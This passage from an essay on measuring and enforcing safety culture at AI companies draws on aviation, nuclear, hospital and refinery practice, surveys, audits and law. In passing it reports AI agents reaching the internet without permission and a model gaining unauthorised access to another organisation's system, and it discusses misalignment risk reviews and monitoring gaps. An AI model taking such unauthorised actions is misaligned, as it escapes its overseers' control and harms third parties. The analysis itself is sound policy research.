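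Critics can reply that protection would shield companies from the consequences of carelessness, and aviation offers an example. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines if they promptly disclose a violation and correct it. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let Southwest keep flying the aircraft for several days before inspecting them. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

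This scheme is a better comparison for an AI safe harbour than NASA's because it protects companies, while NASA's protects individuals, most of whom don't control the budget or the schedule. An engineer at an AI company has no equivalent of a pilot's licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer than a regulator. She therefore needs protection as a whistleblower, which immunity for her company wouldn't give her.

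A narrow safe harbour could still be worthwhile. Courts could exclude a company's analysis of what went wrong, as they do with the NTSB's reports, but leave the logs and other facts available to anyone the company had harmed. The company would qualify only if it reported quickly, preserved the evidence, told the victims and, unlike Southwest, stopped the activity. It would lose the protection if it had ignored earlier warnings. These terms might have given OpenAI a strong reason to report in May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, and little protection for restarting the tests in July.

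Removing names from reports would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have climbed through the wrong altitude in a given month, but only a few companies run tests with thousands of agents, so readers could often guess which one wrote a report. NASA's approach would probably work best for small, common near misses, such as an agent trying a password it isn't allowed to use, because many companies would have similar incidents to report.

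## Can safety culture be measured?

Incident reports reveal an organisation's culture only after something has gone wrong, but its staff can sometimes describe it beforehand. In late 2004, BP had a consulting firm study the culture of its oil refinery in Texas City. More than a thousand workers filled in a questionnaire and over a hundred gave interviews. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the consultants reported in January 2005 that they had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real for so many workers. On 23 March, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people.

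BP had taken comfort from the refinery's low personal injury rate. That rate mostly reflects slips, cuts and falls, so it is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The staff knew more about the danger than the statistics showed, but the managers who received the warning did not act on it in time.

### Hospital questionnaires

Most questionnaires measure *safety climate*, which is how much priority staff currently think their organisation gives to safety. Culture also includes habits and assumptions that people may never have put into words, so a questionnaire captures only part of it.

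The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published its hospital survey on patient safety culture in 2004 and revised it in 2019. The current version has 32 questions on ten topics. Staff say whether they speak up when they see something that could harm a patient, whether colleagues hold mistakes against them, whether their unit has enough people, and whether managers care about safety only after an accident.

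A question's score is the percentage of favourable answers. If 55 of 100 nurses disagree that colleagues hold mistakes against them, the score is 55%. A topic's score is the average of its questions, so three questions with scores of 80%, 70% and 60% give 70%.

Bryan Sexton, Robert Helmreich and colleagues adapted the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire from a survey of airline crews. Health care staff say, for example, whether they would feel safe as patients in their own unit and whether it is hard to speak up about a problem with a patient's care. Researchers convert the five possible answers to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and average them for each of six topics. They usually count a person as positive on a topic if the average is at least 75, the score for agreeing slightly with everything.

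### Nuclear assessments

Nuclear assessors use questionnaires too, but the IAEA's method combines them with interviews, group discussions, observation and a review of documents. Assessors describe what they found before comparing it with what a healthy culture should look like, so that they don't just look for what they expect.

Disagreements between the methods are often the most useful result. Suppose 85% of a plant's staff say in a survey that they can raise concerns, but in interviews several engineers say they have stopped reporting a leaking valve because nobody fixes it. Maintenance records show that managers have postponed the repair four times, and an observer at the morning meeting notices that nobody mentions the valve. The staff may have answered the survey honestly, since these engineers can raise concerns, but the survey does not show that raising them achieves nothing.

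This kind of assessment takes weeks and depends on the assessors' judgement. It also produces no single score, so plants are harder to compare. But simple indicators can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. Until then, the NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer.

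### Reliability and agreement

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers usually check whether people who answer one question on a topic favourably also tend to answer the others favourably. The common measure, Cronbach's alpha, is in its simplest form *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. Four questions with an average correlation of 0.4 give 1.6 / 2.2, or about 0.73, which is just above the usual minimum of 0.7. Eight questions with the same average correlation would give 0.84, so a developer can raise the figure by adding similar questions.

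Reliability doesn't show that the questions measure safety climate. People who like their boss may answer all of them favourably.

A team's score also means little unless its members give broadly similar answers. Suppose two teams of five people rate the statement "I can raise a safety concern here" from 1 to 5. The first team answers 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3, and the second answers 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Both teams average 4, and four people in each agree with the statement, but the second team includes someone who feels unable to raise a concern.

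Researchers measure agreement by comparing the variance of a team's answers with the variance they would expect if people answered at random, which is 2 on a five-point scale. The first team's variance is 0.5, so its agreement is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. The second team's variance is 3, more than random answers would give, so researchers would treat its agreement as zero and normally conclude that the team has no shared climate to measure. But the person who answered 1 may be the most important one to hear from about safety.

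### Do the scores predict accidents?

A score has predictive validity if it predicts what happens later. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues combined the results of 90 studies of workplace safety. Individuals' views of the safety climate correlated with accidents and injuries at −0.14, and the shared views of groups at −0.39. The group correlation is probably stronger partly because averaging removes some of the quirks of individual answers.

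These relationships are useful but modest. At a correlation of −0.39, a workplace with a better-than-average safety climate has roughly a 63% chance of also having a better-than-average accident record, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At −0.14, the chance is about 54%.

Russell Mardon and colleagues compared 179 American hospitals in 2010 and found that those with better scores on safety culture surveys tended to have fewer complications. Seven of the 15 relationships they tested were statistically significant, with coefficients from −0.15 to −0.41. In 2014, Stephanie Morrow and colleagues reported modest correlations between survey scores and the performance of 63 American nuclear sites. With 63 sites, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.25 to be statistically significant.

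Safety climate appears more strongly linked to behaviour than to accidents. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a study of hospital staff, reports a coefficient of 0.62 between safety climate and safety performance, but cautions that research has yet to establish causation. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* reports an indirect effect on accident risk, through stress, of only −0.11. Studies of behaviour often measure climate and behaviour with the same questionnaire, which inflates the link because contented employees are likely to rate everything highly. Even so, *Relationships among Safety Climate, Safety Behavior, and Safety Outcomes*, a study of construction workers, notes that some earlier research found no link between climate and behaviour.

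#### Which causes which?

Suppose a team has a serious accident in March and, because of it, its members rate safety poorly in a June survey. A researcher who compares the June scores with accidents over the previous twelve months will find that a poor safety climate is associated with more accidents, even if the team's climate was fine in February.

In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured safety climate first from those that measured injuries first. Past injuries predicted an organisation's later climate slightly better (a correlation of −0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). They also found that some questionnaires inflated the link by including questions about accidents or risk. But climate still predicted later injuries, and the best single predictor was whether staff thought management was committed to safety.

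An earlier meta-analysis, by Sharon Clarke in 2006, is more favourable to the surveys. Clarke found that the link between safety climate and accidents was consistent across workplaces only in studies that counted accidents after the survey. If the link existed only because accidents affect climate, one would expect the opposite. Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin followed hospital staff in Australia for several years and found that a better climate was followed by higher motivation to work safely, which was followed by more voluntary help with safety. Climate therefore probably affects safety, and accidents also affect climate.

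Underreporting may hide part of safety climate's effect on injuries. In 2008, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared construction companies' official injury records with medical claims. Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, and those with a good climate left out 47%. At these rates, a company with a poor climate and 100 injuries would record about 19, the same number as a company with a good climate and 36 injuries, and a researcher who used the official records would conclude that climate made no difference.

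The best test would be to improve the culture in some workplaces and not others, then compare accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found no studies that tested a change in safety culture this way. It found 11 studies on safety climate and norms. Only two were randomised, and seven used goal-setting and feedback.

Almost all of this evidence concerns common injuries. Nobody has shown that a survey score predicts rare catastrophes, and the Texas City survey is a single case that people remember because the refinery exploded. An alarming survey result is a good reason to investigate, but a reassuring one is weak evidence that a disaster won't happen.

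### When most of the staff don't answer

Suppose an AI company surveys its 1,000 staff and 400 answer. Of those, 300 (75%) say they can raise safety concerns without fear. Depending on how the other 600 feel, the true share of all staff who feel this way could be anywhere from 30% (300 of 1,000) to 90% (900 of 1,000).

If the 400 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about three or four percentage points. But staff choose whether to answer, and frightened people have a reason not to. Overworked people may not answer either, and their teams may be the ones cutting corners. The results could therefore make the safety culture look better than it is, or worse if angry employees are the most eager to reply.

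A higher response rate narrows the range of possible results. If 900 of 1,000 employees answered and 75% of them said yes, the share of all employees who would say yes must be between 67.5% and 77.5%. American hospitals typically get answers from about half of their staff. If a company publishes a percentage without the response rate, readers can't calculate the range for its whole staff.

The average can also hide a team that is afraid to speak up. Suppose 20 of the 400 respondents test models for dangerous abilities, and only four of them say they can raise concerns. Of the other 380 respondents, 296 (78%) say they can. The company still reports 75%, only about three points lower than if it had left out the 20 people who know most about its worst risks.

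Publishing results by team would reveal the problem but could also expose individual respondents. In a team of six, a manager can often guess who gave the one negative answer, so survey firms usually withhold results for very small groups. An outside assessor can reduce this risk by seeing the team's results and giving managers only a summary, provided the staff trust the assessor.

### The AI Safety Index

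No AI company seems to have published a validated survey of its own staff's views on safety culture. Outsiders therefore judge safety culture mostly from what the companies publish and what journalists uncover. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. Mowshowitz follows the company closely and may well be right, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement.

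The most systematic public comparison of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged across the areas.

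The table gives the overall results, the grades for governance and accountability, and the institute's own scores for whistleblowing policies.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Governance | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 |
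| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 |

The whistleblowing scores measure written policies. The institute rated each policy on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy protects people who report a broken safety commitment. It gave a zero wherever it had no information. All nine companies got a zero on tracking how well their reporting systems work, including how quickly they investigate and whether people who report suffer retaliation. Some may track this privately, so the zeros show only that outsiders can't tell whether they do.

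A good policy doesn't guarantee good practice. Meta scored 10 out of 10 for the kinds of retaliation its policy forbids, but the reviewers marked it down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. The agreement carried a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

The indicator closest to safety culture is the one on reporting culture and whistleblowing. It assesses companies' practices mainly through press reports of retaliation, resignations and leaks, which tends to favour companies that journalists ignore. The institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff there are content or that they are afraid to talk. The indicator is also one of four in one of six areas, so it would make up about 4% of a company's overall score if the reviewers gave the four equal weight.

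The index's benchmark for beliefs is that a company should have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute cites no such survey for any of the nine companies. The benchmark needs a minimum response rate. The invented company above would pass with 75% agreement among respondents, but if fewer than two-thirds of the staff who didn't respond felt safe, the share across all staff would be below 70%.

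The institute's own survey goes to companies rather than their employees. Its 35 questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, and five of the nine companies responded. Some answers are informative. For example, OpenAI made the unflattering disclosure that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. But these are official answers, and the institute can't verify them.

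The institute admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's views more than safety. For example, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The index is most useful for showing which companies have published a policy at all, and much less useful for judging whether Anthropic's safety culture is better than OpenAI's.

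### What an auditor could see

An auditor with access to a company's private records could learn more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, including how they make safety decisions, not just their models. The auditors would see governance records and interview staff. They would periodically assess things that change slowly, such as safety culture, review the company again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for systems that change quickly.

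The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At Level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

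The levels describe how much confidence to place in an audit, not how safe the company is. A company with a glowing Level 1 report may be safer than one with a terrible Level 2 report, or it may have hidden more.

Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI companies and could gain work from the proposal. They address this conflict of interest by proposing that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. They warn that audits could turn into box-ticking, which is more likely if auditors replace interviews about culture with a checklist of policies.

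#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

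Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions. Anthropic let outsiders publish serious criticism, which is mildly encouraging about its culture, but the review can't show whether Anthropic would have listened to an engineer who made the same criticism internally.

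METR has since had deeper access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it again agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't see what METR saw, so they have to trust its judgement.

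Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

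These researchers could learn about undocumented practices, such as who gets invited to the meeting before a launch. However, they are studying risks from models rather than assessing culture, and staff may be guarded around them. They could add a culture assessment with little extra effort by interviewing a random sample of staff in private and comparing the answers with decisions in the company's records.

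### Building a survey for AI staff

A survey of AI staff could start with existing questions. Edmondson's scale for psychological safety has seven questions, including whether teammates hold a person's mistakes against them. An AI company could add questions about its own work, such as whether employees could stop a training run without permission, or whether they know what happened to the last concern they raised.

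Researchers could not validate a safety culture survey by comparing companies, because there are too few of them. With nine companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance, and the correlations between safety climate and accidents in Christian's and Beus's meta-analyses were all below 0.4. With 100 teams, about 0.2 is enough. An outside group could therefore survey teams in several companies and later count the near misses in a random sample of each team's logs. Using logs instead of the teams' own reports would avoid penalising the teams that report most honestly.

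### Indicators that are harder to fake

Safety specialists distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which measure conditions that may come before it. AI companies need leading indicators because they can't wait for enough disasters to calculate a rate. Records of decisions that required a sacrifice are harder to fake than policies or survey answers, but a company can still game all of these measures.

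| Indicator | How a company could game it | A partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a serious alert to a decision | Close alerts without investigating them | Outsiders re-examine a sample of closed alerts |
| Time from an event to its discovery | Stop searching old records | Plant harmless test events and count how many staff find |
| Launches delayed or cancelled for safety | Set an unrealistically early date, then "delay" to the real one | Record the date and the criteria for launch before testing |
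| Times executives overrule safety staff | Press staff to soften their advice before anyone records it | Auditors interview those staff in private |
| Share of staff concerns that lead to a change | Count complaints about trivial matters | Outsiders sort concerns by seriousness |

The time from alert to decision is probably the best of these measures for the failures at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs weeks before anyone stopped the tests. But averages would be misleading. Suppose a company closes 99 trivial alerts in two minutes each and takes three days to act on one serious alert. The median time is two minutes and the mean is 45 minutes, and the company can lower the mean by generating more trivial alerts. It should publish its slowest responses to serious alerts and what happened in each case.

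The time from an event to its discovery is a flawed measure of safety culture, because a company that looks for past events can score worse than one that doesn't. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a January 2026 incident in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and the company then searched roughly 481 million more. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes another late discovery, an eleven-month gap in one of the company's safety filters.

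Both delays suggest weak monitoring, but a company that never searched its old transcripts would have had a better figure. Planted test events avoid this problem because the testers know how many there are and when each one happened. If staff find 12 of 20 within a day, the detection rate is 60%, regardless of what the company discovers about its past. Managers could still spoil the test by warning staff about it.

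Delayed launches are good evidence of safety culture because delays cost money, but they need careful interpretation. If one launch in five deserves a delay, the chance that none of ten launches deserves one is about 11% (0.8^10), and for twenty launches it is about 1%. A long run without delays should therefore make outsiders suspicious, though the company may be fixing problems earlier. A company with many delays may be cautious or may be building products carelessly. To tell which, an auditor would have to read what staff wrote before each decision and ask them what they had wanted to write.

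## How are these practices enforced?

An auditor can report that executives overruled their safety staff, but the executives may ignore the report. Governments and customers have four main ways to make them respond. They can withhold approval until a product meets a standard, impose continuing duties and send inspectors, protect employees who speak up, or make the company pay for harm through lawsuits and lost business.

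### Approval before use

A company that can't sell a product until a regulator approves it has a strong reason to produce evidence that the product is safe. The FDA has this approval power over many medical devices, and the FAA has it over aircraft designs. But the regulator assesses the product as it is on one date, and its approval is weak evidence of how the company will treat a warning two years later.

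Requiring approval would also be hard to reconcile with how companies now release general-purpose AI. If each review took 90 days and a company made four major updates a year, the company would have an update under review almost every day. Neither EU law nor US federal law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

### Safety management systems in aviation

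Some rules place a continuing duty on the organisation instead of the product. American airlines, for example, must run a safety management system. Congress ordered this rule in 2010, after a regional airliner crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people. The FAA issued it in 2015, gave airlines until 2018 to comply, and extended it in 2024 to charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers.

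An airline must name one executive who is accountable for safety. It must analyse the risks before it introduces or changes a system or procedure, then monitor whether its controls work, partly through confidential reports from staff. It must also train people for their part in the process. FAA inspectors check all this and can fine the airline or suspend its certificate. Uber had no such duty to analyse the risks before it cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

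A company can have a safety management system that exists only on paper. Boeing began adopting one before the FAA required it. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by Congress reported that Boeing's procedures matched the international and FAA frameworks, but that they confused employees and that senior managers saw the company's safety culture differently from other staff. In January 2024, a section of the fuselage had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA then barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month, and did not raise the limit until October 2025. The limit probably put more pressure on Boeing than a finding about paperwork would have.

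### How the nuclear regulator uses a policy statement

The NRC's 2011 statement on safety culture, with its nine traits, sets out what the agency expects of the companies it licenses. The statement is not a regulation, so the NRC can't fine a plant for lacking one of the traits, such as a questioning attitude.

This expectation has affected plants mainly through inspections. If an inspector found that a pump had failed because technicians skipped a step, for example, the inspector would also record which aspect of the plant's culture best explained the failure. If the same explanation kept coming up, the NRC asked managers what they were doing about it. When a plant's performance fell far enough, the NRC could ask for an independent assessment of its culture or send specialists to do one.

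This approach ties the assessment of culture to events, so a plant can't satisfy inspectors with a better mission statement. Its weakness is that inspectors examine culture closely only after something has gone wrong. It also depends on having enough inspectors, and the NRC has approved a large cut in inspection resources.

### What European law requires

#### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under paragraph 4(b), they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely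 on the output.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the bias itself. They also argue that a duty aimed mainly at providers doesn't match the causes of the bias. If a hospital gives a doctor 20 minutes to sign 40 AI-drafted orders, the hospital has created much of the risk, and the software provider can't change the doctor's schedule. However, the Act separately requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

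Awareness is a weak remedy. Physicians who had taken a course on AI still accepted planted errors, and developers who knew the dangers of agents approved more actions without close review. Article 14 will achieve little if regulators accept an on-screen warning as compliance. But its first paragraph requires *effective* oversight, and they could test this by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch.

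For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, Article 14 usually requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval will probably catch fewer mistakes, like a radiologist who sees an AI system's verdict. The requirement will therefore protect people only if regulators take "separately" to mean that neither reviewer sees the other's answer.

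The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

#### "A healthy risk culture"

Measure 8.3 of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest of any European text to regulating safety culture. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people who manage systemic risks (large-scale harm from the most advanced models) "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

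The measure lists seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
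- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true.

These examples match what Reason and the NRC look for, but they are joined by "and/or", so a company doesn't have to meet them all. They also have no thresholds, so a company could cite a survey that most of its staff didn't answer.

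Measure 8.1 is easier to check. A company can satisfy it by, among other things, making a board committee or independent body responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and having at least one executive who monitors the risk and does not also run research or product development. An official could verify these arrangements from an organisation chart, but could not tell from it whether the other executives listen to the one monitoring risk.

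The code is voluntary. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

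How well the Commission uses these powers will depend partly on its staff. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, hire faster, and be able to compete for technical experts. An inspector who has never worked on a frontier model will find it hard to tell whether a well-written approach to risk is also well reasoned.

### Protection for people who speak up

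In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show why ordinary whistleblower laws don't suit AI. Most protect people who report a crime or other violation, but many of the dangers that AI researchers worry about are legal.

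#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly fills this gap. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using a contract to silence them. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the company's response to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

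The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer three weeks after she warned the attorney general. She has to show that her warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

But the law sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. An engineer who had foreseen in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents might break into another company would have had to judge whether the damage could reach a billion dollars. The protection also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents, and nobody knows how broadly courts will read that phrase.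 Any employee can report a violation of the law itself, such as a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill covered them, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

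#### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described an early version that protected staff who reported a substantial risk of critical harm. The final law omits these protections. The omission matters less because New York's general labour law already protects workers, including contractors, who report substantial dangers to public health or safety.

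The RAISE Act also gives its regulator more power than California's law does. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write new rules, which California's agency mostly cannot. The office could, for example, require companies to submit more information after an incident, such as who decided to restart a test, a detail OpenAI's report left out. However, President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

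Congress has considered broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It was still a proposal in August.

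#### What companies have changed

OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement terms in May 2024. In a safety policy that October, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. These changes are easy to make and remove an obvious obstacle to raising concerns. But a company can rewrite its policy, and an employee who relied on it may have no legal claim.

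Employees who are free to raise concerns may still be ignored. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a New York Times report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, better whistleblower protection inside OpenAI would not have been enough, because the employees had already spoken up. They would have needed someone outside the company who could act on their warnings.

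### Do the penalties deter anyone?

| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

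The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. Both states define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. Even the smallest such company takes in enough to cover the maximum California penalty in about 18 hours, and the state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower, up to $10,000, in about ten minutes. A company that expected to lose a week's revenue by delaying a launch would save money by paying the fine, although fines for several violations could add up and the publicity might hurt more.

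Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's penalties were originally ten times as high as they are now. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives individuals no right to sue for violations, so enforcement depends on the attorney general. In California, a whistleblower can sue over retaliation and recover damages, which should worry a company more than the fine.

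Lost business can cost a company far more than a fine. Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of about $244 million over the 737 MAX, while the grounding of the aircraft cost it roughly $20 billion. Nuclear operators face similar pressure through insurance, because their mutual insurer considers the safety ratings an industry body gives them. Hospitals and banks that buy AI could refuse to sign a contract until the developer shares its test results or agrees to an audit.

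Lawsuits can't make a company pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, so liability would give it a tenth of the incentive it should have. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and victims may struggle to prove which decision caused it. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make such cases easier to bring, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill would do more to help people with ordinary injuries than to prevent a catastrophe.

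### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access from inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would match the commitment. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Lau and colleagues describe the accord as voluntary. California had gone further that month with two laws that set up ways to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

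Voluntary cooperation can also expose companies to antitrust lawsuits. Four people who pay for chatbots have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' coordinated slowdown violated antitrust law. A company that slows down because a statute requires it doesn't have this problem.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would combine approval with continuing inspection, which suits a technology that changes between approvals.

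David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. One reason to take the charge seriously is that fixed costs burden smaller companies more. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.05% of one earning $20 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to the plan. He wants regulation, but not from the head of a company that is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

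Amodei's interests don't determine whether the proposals are good. Some would hurt Anthropic, including a power to block its training runs. The waiting period would mostly affect the leading companies, though it could also protect whichever of them was ahead when it began. Evaluators inside labs are the easiest part to capture, because a company can influence them by choosing them, paying them or deciding what they can publish. A law could reduce that risk by having a public body choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them. New York already makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them.

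Congress has shown little interest so far. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. In December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

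### Can a government legislate culture?

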